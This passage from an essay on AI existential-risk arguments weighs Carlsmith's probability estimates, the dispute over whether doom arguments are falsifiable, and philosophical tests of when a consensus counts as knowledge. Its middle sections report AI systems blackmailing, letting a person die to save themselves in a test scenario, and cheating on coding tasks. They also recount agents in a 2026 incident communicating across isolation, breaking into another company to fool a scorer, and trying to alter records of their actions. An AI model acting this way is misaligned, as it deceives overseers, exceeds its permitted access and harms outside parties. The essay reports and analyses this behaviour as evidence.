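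Carlsmith tried to test how much his presentation of the argument affected his estimate. He reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and he rewrote it as a list of ways things could go well. Both versions again gave about 5%. This was a weak check, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also replied, in the thread on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that someone who refuses to break a claim into parts may overlook how many things have to be true at once.

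Multiplication also goes wrong when the premises share a hidden cause. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are hard to control, each of three further steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if they are easy to control, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a 50% chance, so it is tempting to multiply:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

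The correct calculation treats the two possibilities separately:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

The first answer is half what it should be because if one step goes wrong, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the next step more likely to go wrong too. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities should allow for this, but he admits that people struggle to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true.

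Shared errors can also make an estimate too high. Almost all of Carlsmith's premises depend on the idea of a planning, strategically aware system, and if that idea doesn't describe real AI well, several of them fail together. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has said that long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts make him uneasy for similar reasons. Carlsmith shares some of this unease. He calls his scenario "a very specific way things could go" and senses that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. He adds that the people he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures but had no reliable way to do so.

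The philosopher David Thorstad has concentrated on the intelligence explosion, a premise that many versions of the case require, though Carlsmith's does not. He argues that such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given, partly because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### The charge that the case is unfalsifiable

Carlsmith at least stated his premises so that others could dispute them one by one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for not doing this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy", so they have a large financial interest in the question.

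Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want from what its developers rewarded, just as nobody who knew only that natural selection rewards reproduction would have predicted that people would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues found that the chapter making this argument contains an 800-word conversation between two aliens and a longer story about an imaginary AI company, but practically no research on real systems. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence exists.

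Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this argument, because one could explain away anybody's good behaviour in the same way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

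The comparison between chatbots and colleagues is imperfect. We know a great deal about why people bring cookies to work and how rarely they poison them, but we have no such record for superhuman AI. It is also reasonable to discount trained behaviour, as an employer discounts a rehearsed interview answer. But if Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour because of training, they should also discount bad behaviour that training or instructions can explain.

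The critics' own account of AI training also rests on an analogy. They argue that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what it learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They therefore compare training to a child's upbringing. Someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers don't choose each connection themselves but choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a standard way of updating the network, both of which could easily be encoded in DNA. Developers' ability to adjust every connection therefore doesn't show that they can control which goals the system acquires.

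The most important disagreement is over whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but that the methods must work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. They expect many systems to fall between a powerless program and one that can conquer the world. These systems would resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft can resist a good deal of outside control but can't take over the world. They note that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, found problems and fixed them.

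That record is evidence that correction works on systems that cannot effectively resist it. It is weaker evidence about systems that could hide a fault or prevent a repair, which are the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith took a middle position. He thought gradual progress would probably give people many chances to correct failures, but that they might still miss some, or race ahead for fear of losing to a competitor.

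### Replies to the charge

Several people answered that an argument can be evidence without an experiment. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay wrote that if someone can describe a way for a capable system to deceive its trainers, this is a reason to worry about future systems even if no current one can do it. Engineers reason this way when they calculate that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without watching it fall. But they can trust the calculation because other people have tested the theory behind it on thousands of beams. No theory of AI goals has a comparable record, so this kind of argument can justify concern about AI more easily than it can justify near-certainty.

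Another reply is that nobody can observe an unprecedented event before it happens, which is true. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, whose author expects developers to solve the problem by gradual improvement, accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. On this view, a person's estimate depends largely on their prior and on how much they trust theory. Being hard to test therefore makes a claim less certain but doesn't show that it is false.

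People worried about AI catastrophe also say that parts of their case do make predictions. Whether a prediction can be tested depends on the view it is compared with. If a worried person expects AI systems to form plans and work around obstacles, and a skeptic expects them to remain passive tools, events can show who is right. But another skeptic might also expect planning and rule-breaking, and think that people will cope. That skeptic and the worried person might expect the same events before a crisis, in which case neither could refute the other in advance.

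People also dispute who deserves credit for the successful predictions. Supporters sometimes say that Yudkowsky foresaw how AI systems would go wrong. In the same discussion, a critic answered that researchers had noticed such failures before he wrote about them, and cited a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded their program for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The example supports the premise that systems may learn something other than what their designers intended, but it doesn't suggest that Yudkowsky deserves special credit or that such mistakes lead to catastrophe.

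Much of the remaining discussion was about money. One commenter found it hard to trust the founders of a company that aims to replace human labour. Another replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, and that donors might leave if he announced that the risk was low. Barnett said he had formed his views before he could profit from them. Yudkowsky, commenting on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, recalled that he had already changed the institute's mission twice, and that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Both sides have a financial motive, so pointing to motives doesn't help much in judging the arguments.

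### Laboratory findings

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from real systems. Barnett and colleagues list the six items:

- Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming, and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to save themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
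- xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one would expect this behaviour from systems whose drives only partly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the behaviour fits "human drives" better than alien ones. They add that the systems rarely behave this way.

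The theory that AI has human drives and the theory that its drives are alien are both compatible with too many kinds of behaviour. People have done almost everything, so nearly any behaviour fits the first theory. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply by S.K., tries to find more distinctive evidence and points to the preoccupation with spirals that several chatbots developed without anyone asking for it. It also argues that human drives would be little comfort, given what people did under the Nazis. That is a fair point about danger, but it abandons the claim that the drives are alien, which Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument depends on.

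The six items differ in strength as evidence. A model that cheats on ordinary programming tasks gives evidence about real use, since the tasks weren't designed to provoke cheating. A model that chooses to let someone die in an invented scenario shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur elsewhere. Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so it is better evidence of how easily developers can cause harm by accident than of a hidden goal.

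Sceptics can also read too much into the lack of worse behaviour. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. As S.K. replies, no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. If we would expect to see no such plots whether or not AI will later become dangerous, their absence is very weak evidence that it won't.

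### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious evidence so far comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack.

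Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have launched the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept a false success. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and some looked for ways to alter the records of their actions.

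In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. He also notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the July episode wasn't the first of its kind.

The investigation relied heavily on AI agents because there was so much material to read, and the researchers say these agents were often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, which led a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* to deny that the inquiry was independent. The researchers say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they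 accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident disagree about whether it was an engineering failure or a sign of something worse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* stresses that the main model was an internal prototype not intended for release, and examines why the safeguards failed. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary.

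Much of what happened had ordinary causes. The tasks were faulty, the barriers between agents were weak, and the agents had been told to hack something. Conventional software would also have gone wrong under these conditions, but it would have stopped, crashed or returned a wrong answer when given an impossible task. A leak between programs might have spread an error, but hundreds of programs would not have divided up the work of getting around a rule they had correctly identified.

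The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal over several days and in large groups. It is also good evidence that the goal can conflict with what people want, although the agents were pursuing a passing score, which is close to what the test rewarded. The evidence for the premise about control is mixed. The agents sought access to another company's computers because it would help them with their task, which is a small example of the behaviour that Carlsmith and others had feared. But the investigators did not report that the agents wanted lasting power or meant to harm anyone.

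### How far the incident should move an estimate

Each side can claim to have expected something like this incident. In 2021, Carlsmith predicted that a good number of "warning shots" would come before any really damaging failure, meaning early failures that people notice and can respond to. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI to pursue aims that only partly match its instructions. Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, which includes attempts to fool a scorer, among the most plausible future risks. None of them had forecast an incident of this size, or said how likely one would be if their views were wrong.

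The second omission matters more, because it leaves the likelihood ratio unknown. Take someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and two kinds of observation:

| Chance of the observation if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

In the first row the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%. In the second row the ratio is 9, which brings the odds to even. The observation fits the theory of catastrophe equally well in both rows. The ratios differ because, if the theory were false, the observation would be more surprising in the second row than in the first.

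The last column shows how far an estimate should fall if the predicted misbehaviour does not appear. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thought serious misbehaviour was 90% likely on the way to catastrophe and 60% likely otherwise, would have had to lower their estimate to about 3% if none had appeared. Anyone who would have stayed at 10% after years of good behaviour cannot consistently raise their estimate when the behaviour is bad.

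The Hugging Face incident probably belongs nearer the first row than the second, at least for catastrophe as a whole. Companies that give capable agents impossible tasks behind weak barriers could expect trouble even if people later learn to control AI. The incident should be much more surprising to someone who had expected AI to remain a passive tool, and that person has good reason to change their mind about the second premise.

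An incident that reveals a danger can also reduce it by making people more careful. Suppose someone responds to the incident by raising the probability of Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard safe systems are to build, from 40% to 60%. With his other figures unchanged, the overall risk rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. But if they also expect the incident to make companies and governments more careful, and so lower the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, the overall risk falls back to about 5.3%. Two people could therefore agree on what happened in July but disagree about whether it made catastrophe more likely, because they expect different responses.

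Later incidents could be more informative. If developers repair a fault and it stays repaired in more capable models, that would support the view of Barnett and colleagues. If the models behave well in tests but show the fault again when cues suggest they are not being monitored, that would support the case for catastrophe, especially if they also gather resources that are useless for their assigned tasks. Either result would be stronger evidence if both sides recorded beforehand how likely they thought it was.

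A long run of successful repairs would count against Carlsmith's third premise. It would be much weaker evidence against the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect methods that work on weak systems to fail on the first one strong enough to win. Critics are largely right to call that prediction unfalsifiable, unless Yudkowsky and Soares can name something about weaker systems that would show the failure won't happen.

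## How can one tell a well-founded consensus from mere agreement?

People who cannot test a claim themselves usually look at who believes it. Someone who cannot check Carlsmith's premises can still notice that many intelligent people accept them and that other intelligent people do not. Scientists also rely on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) points out that they repeat only some of one another's experiments, and that no single member of a large physics experiment understands all the evidence. Relying on others therefore does not show that a group has gone wrong. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when agreement gives an outsider reason to believe a claim, but they had established sciences in mind, and the tests fit a young field like AI safety only roughly.

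### Ruling out other explanations

Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, treats an agreement as an event that needs explaining. Perhaps the members of the group know something. Perhaps they are afraid, or share an ideology or a paymaster. Agreement is strong evidence of knowledge only if it is much more probable on the first explanation than on the others, which is a likelihood ratio again. Tucker argues that the ratio tends to be high when a consensus meets three conditions:

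- Nobody forced it. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories risked the Gulag, so their agreement meant little.
- It is "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that the people who agree have no other trait in common that could explain why they do.
- The group is large.

The second condition matters most. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) explains that Tucker compares it to a controlled experiment. Researchers can credit an effect to a drug only if the patients who took it have nothing else in common. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes an example from a later book by Tucker. People who accept evolution include atheists and believers of many faiths, while almost all creationists come from American Protestantism and read the Bible literally. A shared bias therefore explains the creationists' agreement better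 than knowledge does.

To show why size matters, Tucker imagines four scientists who agree: a professor, her assistant, her former student, and a junior colleague who needs her vote to keep his job. He thinks a few hundred people in different places and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of experts understand a question, they may well be right, but an outsider learns nothing from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning instead.

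The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that a varied group can agree by accident, because different biases can push people the same way. Miller's example is stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them, although some researchers suspected bacteria. An eminent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from treating a chronic illness than they would have from one course of antibiotics. These three influences acted separately on different people, but all favoured the wrong answer. Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 to support the bacterial theory, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

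Tucker could reply that many independent biases will almost never all favor the same conclusion. Miller answers with a calculation. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%, and most people would call 90 out of 100 a consensus. Tucker's argument therefore works only if consensus means unanimity, which real groups almost never reach. The calculation's weakness is that it assumes each person is very likely to accept the claim. The ulcer story is meant to show that people can be that likely to accept a false claim.

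People can also abuse Tucker's test. A reader of Godfrey's post remarked that everyone who wants to dismiss an opposing view already describes its holders as a narrow group with an obvious bias. This is common in the AI debate, where critics describe people worried about AI as a sect with rich patrons, and some of those worried describe sceptics as people with a product to sell. Either description may be accurate for some of the people it covers, but Tucker's test also requires showing that the bias explains the group's agreement better than the evidence does.

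### Miller's three conditions

Miller thinks Tucker was looking for the right thing, but indirectly. Different kinds of people matter mainly because they tend to use different kinds of evidence, so one should check the evidence as well as the people. Miller thinks a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when three conditions, each a matter of degree, hold together.

The first is **social calibration**, which means that the members use terms in the same way and share standards of evidence. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, governments agreed on a document that used phrases such as "women's empowerment" but let each government interpret them in its own way. Miller's source for the case calls this a functional consensus, one that lets people act as if they agreed. The 2023 statement on extinction from AI is similar, because its signatories agreed on a priority but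 not on the probability, date or cause of disaster.

The second is the **apparent consilience of evidence**, meaning that lines of evidence from different methods seem to support the same conclusion and that the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against its view. Miller writes "apparent" because scientists have several respectable ways to weigh mixed evidence, which can give different results for the same data. Much of the case for AI catastrophe has come from one kind of source, argument. Laboratory tests and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are a second kind, though they bear on only some of the premises.

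The third is **social diversity**. Suppose scientists agree that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer, and population studies and chemical analyses both support them. Then you discover that tobacco companies paid for all of the research. The funding now explains the agreement better than the claim being true does. Miller concludes that varied evidence is not enough, and that people with different employers, interests and backgrounds must have produced and judged it, partly because there are biases nobody has thought to look for.

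The comparison with AI safety, where one funder has supported much of the research, is uncomfortable but imperfect. A tobacco company gains from a particular result. A foundation that funds AI safety would presumably be glad to learn that humanity is safe, although its staff might lose their jobs as a result. The companies that build AI are closer to Miller's example, and they gain from some warnings as well as some reassurances.

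Jacob Stegenga rejects the third condition. According to Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga accepts that diverse groups tend to take in more evidence, but sees diversity as a means that a group could do without. On his view, a group needs procedures that use all the evidence and leave little room for personal interpretation, and too many perspectives can make it harder to limit interpretation. His objection is strongest where strict procedures exist, as they do for drug trials. There are no equivalent procedures for estimating the probability that AI kills everyone, so people rely on personal judgement, and it matters more whose judgement it is.

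A consensus can fail these tests and still be correct. Miller states that failure shows only that the agreement adds nothing to the reasons behind it. Those reasons may be excellent, and if they are, one should cite them rather than the number of people who agree.

### Longino on criticism

Helen Longino is less concerned with who agrees than with what a claim has had to survive. Her starting point is that data never pick out a theory unaided. People need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for, so the same data can support different hypotheses. That is how the worried and the sceptical can disagree about a test in which a model resists shutdown. People rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, and somebody who doesn't share them has to point them out. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, lists four features that a community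 needs if its consensus is to qualify as knowledge:

1. It has recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. It takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response. Tolerating critics is not enough.
3. It has public standards by which anyone, including an outsider, can judge its work.
4. Intellectual authority is equal, so that agreement does not come from power or from shutting out dissenters.

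She adds that the fourth does not give everyone an equal say on every matter regardless of their training, and in later work she calls it "tempered" equality.

The main objection is that the conditions give the wrong answers whether read loosely or strictly. According to Miller, Alvin Goldman pointed out that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals would pass on a loose reading, while evolutionary biologists would fail on a strict one because they decline to debate creationists. Solomon and Alan Richardson add that scientists have gained knowledge without meeting these conditions, and that a community can meet them for a long time without anyone making the criticism it needs.

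The AI safety community also does well on a loose reading of the conditions, since it has open forums, long critical posts and an explicit standard in Bayes' rule. It does worse on a strict reading, because researchers need the trust of existing members to post on the Alignment Forum. AI ethics researchers who will not discuss extinction would also fail the strict reading. Uptake is the most useful of the four conditions, because an outsider can look for it in the record without deciding who was right.

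Longino also assumes that discussion improves beliefs, but the research on that is mixed. Some psychological studies found that it leads groups towards the truth, while Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite others in which it made groups more extreme. Both would rather combine judgements that people have made separately. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, eight weeks of argument made neither side more extreme. But that project brought opponents together, and discussion is more likely to make a group extreme when its members already agree.

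### When a belief's origin counts against it

Many criticisms of the fear of AI focus on its origins in science fiction, mailing lists and the work of a few charismatic writers. Rejecting a claim only because of its source is the genetic fallacy, but origins are sometimes relevant, and philosophers have tried to work out when.

The best-known example is G. A. Cohen's. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, and there he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, though both groups had heard the arguments. Cohen believed he had good reasons for his view, but also that he would probably have rejected those reasons if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him.

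Roger White, in his 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because…", doubted that such discoveries add much. Perhaps Cohen should worry that able people at Harvard disagreed with him, but he already knew that they did, and how he came to be at Oxford does not give their disagreement more weight.

Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that learning what influenced a belief matters when it gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Lacking independent proof that you are reliable is not such a reason, since everybody lacks that proof about their most basic beliefs. We would have to give up nearly all our beliefs if they were discredited by any influence of the kind alleged in the common accusation "you just believe that because you are a liberal."

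Suppose eight in ten people who join a reading group come out worried about AI. That figure alone doesn't show whether their worry is well founded, because the books may be right. But suppose the group spent the previous year on a different danger, which turned out to be imaginary, and eight in ten came out worried about that too. This is reason to think that the group worries people whether or not there is anything to fear. A member's worry after attending is then no evidence of danger, and the member should reassess the arguments, preferably with someone who has never attended.

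The nanotechnology forecasts are evidence of this kind about some early members of the worried communities. They show that the circle around the extropian list could become confident of a date with little reason. They bear less on people who joined that circle for other reasons or never belonged to it, such as Hinton.

Defenders rightly reply that scepticism has social origins too. Forecasting tournaments tend to reward people for expecting little change, and someone who has earned a reputation that way may apply the same habit to a question where it fails. The underestimates of AI progress in 2022 are independent evidence that it sometimes fails. A computer scientist who spent decades hearing that only cranks talked about thinking machines has also been influenced by something other than evidence.

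This reply does not cancel the criticism, because neither side can justify keeping its estimate unchanged by pointing to the other's biased origins. If each side has reason to distrust how it formed its initial estimate, each has reason to move away from it, so the worried should lower their estimates of the risk somewhat and the sceptics should raise theirs. How far each should move depends on how bad each side's record is.

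### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have never shared their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% for some claim, and each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Ann's signal favours the claim, so she moves to 70%, while Bob's goes against it, so he moves to 30%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. The signals are equally strong and opposed, so both return to 50%. In more complicated cases people may have to exchange numbers several times, but they still end up with the same probability.

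*Are Disagreements Honest?*, a paper that Hanson co-wrote, reviews this literature and calls it a robust result that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. The participants in the 2023 collaboration knowingly disagreed to the end, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions did not hold for them. There are four candidates:

- **A common prior.** Subjective Bayesians see no reason why rational people must share one.
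- **Updating by Bayes' rule.** Real people misjudge evidence, forget it and get tired.
- **Common knowledge.** Nobody can complete an endless series of "she knows that I know", and people are often unsure exactly what they themselves believe.
- **Trust in the other's honesty and competence.** If Ann suspects that Bob has misread his signal, or is exaggerating, she has no reason to move all the way.

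The first matters most here. Suppose Ann's prior is 25% and Bob's is 0.1%, each knows the other's prior, and they receive the same two signals as before. Ann rises to about 44% and Bob falls to about 0.04%. After they exchange numbers and correctly infer each other's signals, they return to 25% and 0.1%, so they disagree as much as when they began, even though both reasoned perfectly.

Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects Keith Lehrer's claim that people who have the same information, and who respect one another's judgement at all, should revise their opinions until they agree. Kelly argues that what matters is what the evidence supports, and that a person who has judged it correctly need not give way just because an equally able colleague has judged it wrongly. This is hard to apply to the AI debate, because each side believes that it judged the evidence correctly.

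### Hanson's argument about origins

Aumann's theorem is of little use if people may start wherever they like. Hanson tried to close this gap by asking what people should believe about how they got their priors. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006), he gives each person a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities that also covers the ways in which everyone's priors might have turned out. He then requires the two to fit together:

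q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here E is an event, p₁ is your prior, p₂ is the other person's prior, and q is your pre-prior. In words, your prior for the event should be the probability you would reach if you started from your pre-prior and then learned which priors the two of you had received. Hanson calls someone who meets this condition pre-rational.

Suppose a gene makes people optimists or pessimists, and you inherited the pessimist's version while your sister inherited the optimist's. You started with a 25% probability of AI catastrophe and she started with 0.1%. You each had the same chance of inheriting either version, regardless of how dangerous AI is. Before learning which one you had, you would have had a single probability of catastrophe. The result carries no information about AI, so learning it should not move you to 25% or your sister to 0.1%. To keep your number, you must believe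 that you would have started elsewhere only if the real danger had been different, and that your sister's starting point, given yours, is unrelated to the danger. Hanson concludes that you appear to have no basis for trusting your prior over other people's unless you have some basis for thinking it came from a process substantially better at tracking the truth.

Critics object that the pre-prior has to come from somewhere too. If two people have different pre-priors, they can each be pre-rational and still disagree, and stepping back to a "pre-pre-prior" only repeats the problem. Hanson concedes in his title that people with different priors must disagree about where those priors came from, so his case also depends on the belief that such disputes should be rare. Yudkowsky, by contrast, holds that every chain of justification stops somewhere, so a bias in the process that gave you your starting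 point is not by itself a reason to abandon it, and other people's disbelief counts for little if you have strong reasons of your own. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on the paper, judges the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful thought, since it would, if correct, be a strong reason to accept common priors. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reports that the paper was published only after eight rejections and had 17 citations twelve years later, so few scholars have tested it.

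Caution is also needed because economists use "prior" to mean what a person believed before receiving any evidence, and the 25% and 0.1% in the 2023 study were not priors in that sense. A worried researcher can reasonably tell Hanson that her starting point was ordinary and that she has seen more evidence than the sceptics have, but she must then say what that evidence is and why it did not persuade people who have since heard it. The same goes for a sceptic who attributes his low number to long practice at forecasting. Hanson's question is worth asking both of them, even if his theorem applies to neither.

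### A procedure and three cases

These ideas suggest six things that an outsider can look up without first deciding who is right about AI.

1. **Date the belief.** If people held it before the evidence they now cite existed, that evidence did not cause it.
2. **Trace its sources.** Find out whom the members read or heard, and whether those people had reason to know.
3. **Count the independent sources.** A thousand people who repeat one essay count as little more than one.
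4. **Look for dissenters who stayed and were answered.** This is Longino's uptake in its most visible form, and it guards against groups that look unanimous because their critics left.
5. **Look for recorded changes of mind,** especially changes that cost the person something.
6. **Compare the group with one selected differently.** If people who came to the question by another route agree, the way the first group recruits its members is a less likely explanation.

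In the table, "shown" means that the record establishes the entry, whether or not the entry reflects well on the group. The first column is about the belief that assemblers would arrive by about 2010.

| Step | Nanotechnology believers, around 2000 | AI safety community, 2026 | Sceptical superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Shown: late 1990s, before anyone had built a working part | Shown: the core argument dates from 1965, the community from about 2000 | Unknown: on record since 2022, formed at some earlier time |
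| Sources | Shown for Yudkowsky: mainly Drexler, the technology's chief advocate | Shown: Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, then shared reading lists | Unknown: they cite the slowness of most change, but not where they learned to start from it |
| Independent sources | Unknown: Yudkowsky used several expert guesses whose basis he did not give | Disputed: a few original arguments, with newer tests by overlapping authors | Unknown: they made their first forecasts alone, but perhaps by one shared rule |
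| Dissenters | Disputed: Drexler answered Smalley on "fat fingers", but had only calculations on "sticky" ones | Shown: critics such as Garfinkel stayed and received detailed replies | Unknown: they debated worried experts, but there is little on dissent in their own ranks |
| Changes of mind | Unknown: it is unclear when Yudkowsky dropped his date | Shown: the Singularity Institute reversed its aim, and Carlsmith's 5% rose above 10% | Shown, but tiny: from 0.10% to 0.12% in the 2023 study |
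| Differently selected group | Shown: a National Research Council committee gave early dates no support | Disputed: machine-learning researchers gave 10%, but nine in ten did not reply | Shown: AI experts in the same tournament gave 3% for extinction, against 0.38% |

The nanotechnology forecast does badly. Smalley's criticism and the committee's report came after 2000, but a careful reader could have taken the first two steps right away and traced the confident date to one enthusiast's guess. The separate belief that assemblers are possible in principle would do better, because it rested on more than guesses.

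The AI safety community has a much better record of criticism and of changed minds than the nanotechnology believers had, but its sources have a similar weakness. Good's argument came long before any machine that could test it. This does not discredit the argument, since later machines could have refuted parts of it, but it does mean that most members accepted the conclusion before they saw the evidence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the size of the group. The comparison with machine-learning researchers gives some support to the view that the danger is real enough to take seriously, but little to the higher estimates common inside the community.

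Superforecasters have the most "unknown" entries. Ethnographers, journalists and critics have spent years tracing the beliefs of people who worry about AI risk, but hardly anyone has done the same for the people who doubt them. It would be unfair to count these gaps against superforecasters, or to count them in their favour, as people do when they treat the sceptical estimate as free of social influence. Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Somebody could ask superforecasters whom they defer to about extinction, just as forum users were asked whom they defer to about AI timelines in the October 2022 survey.
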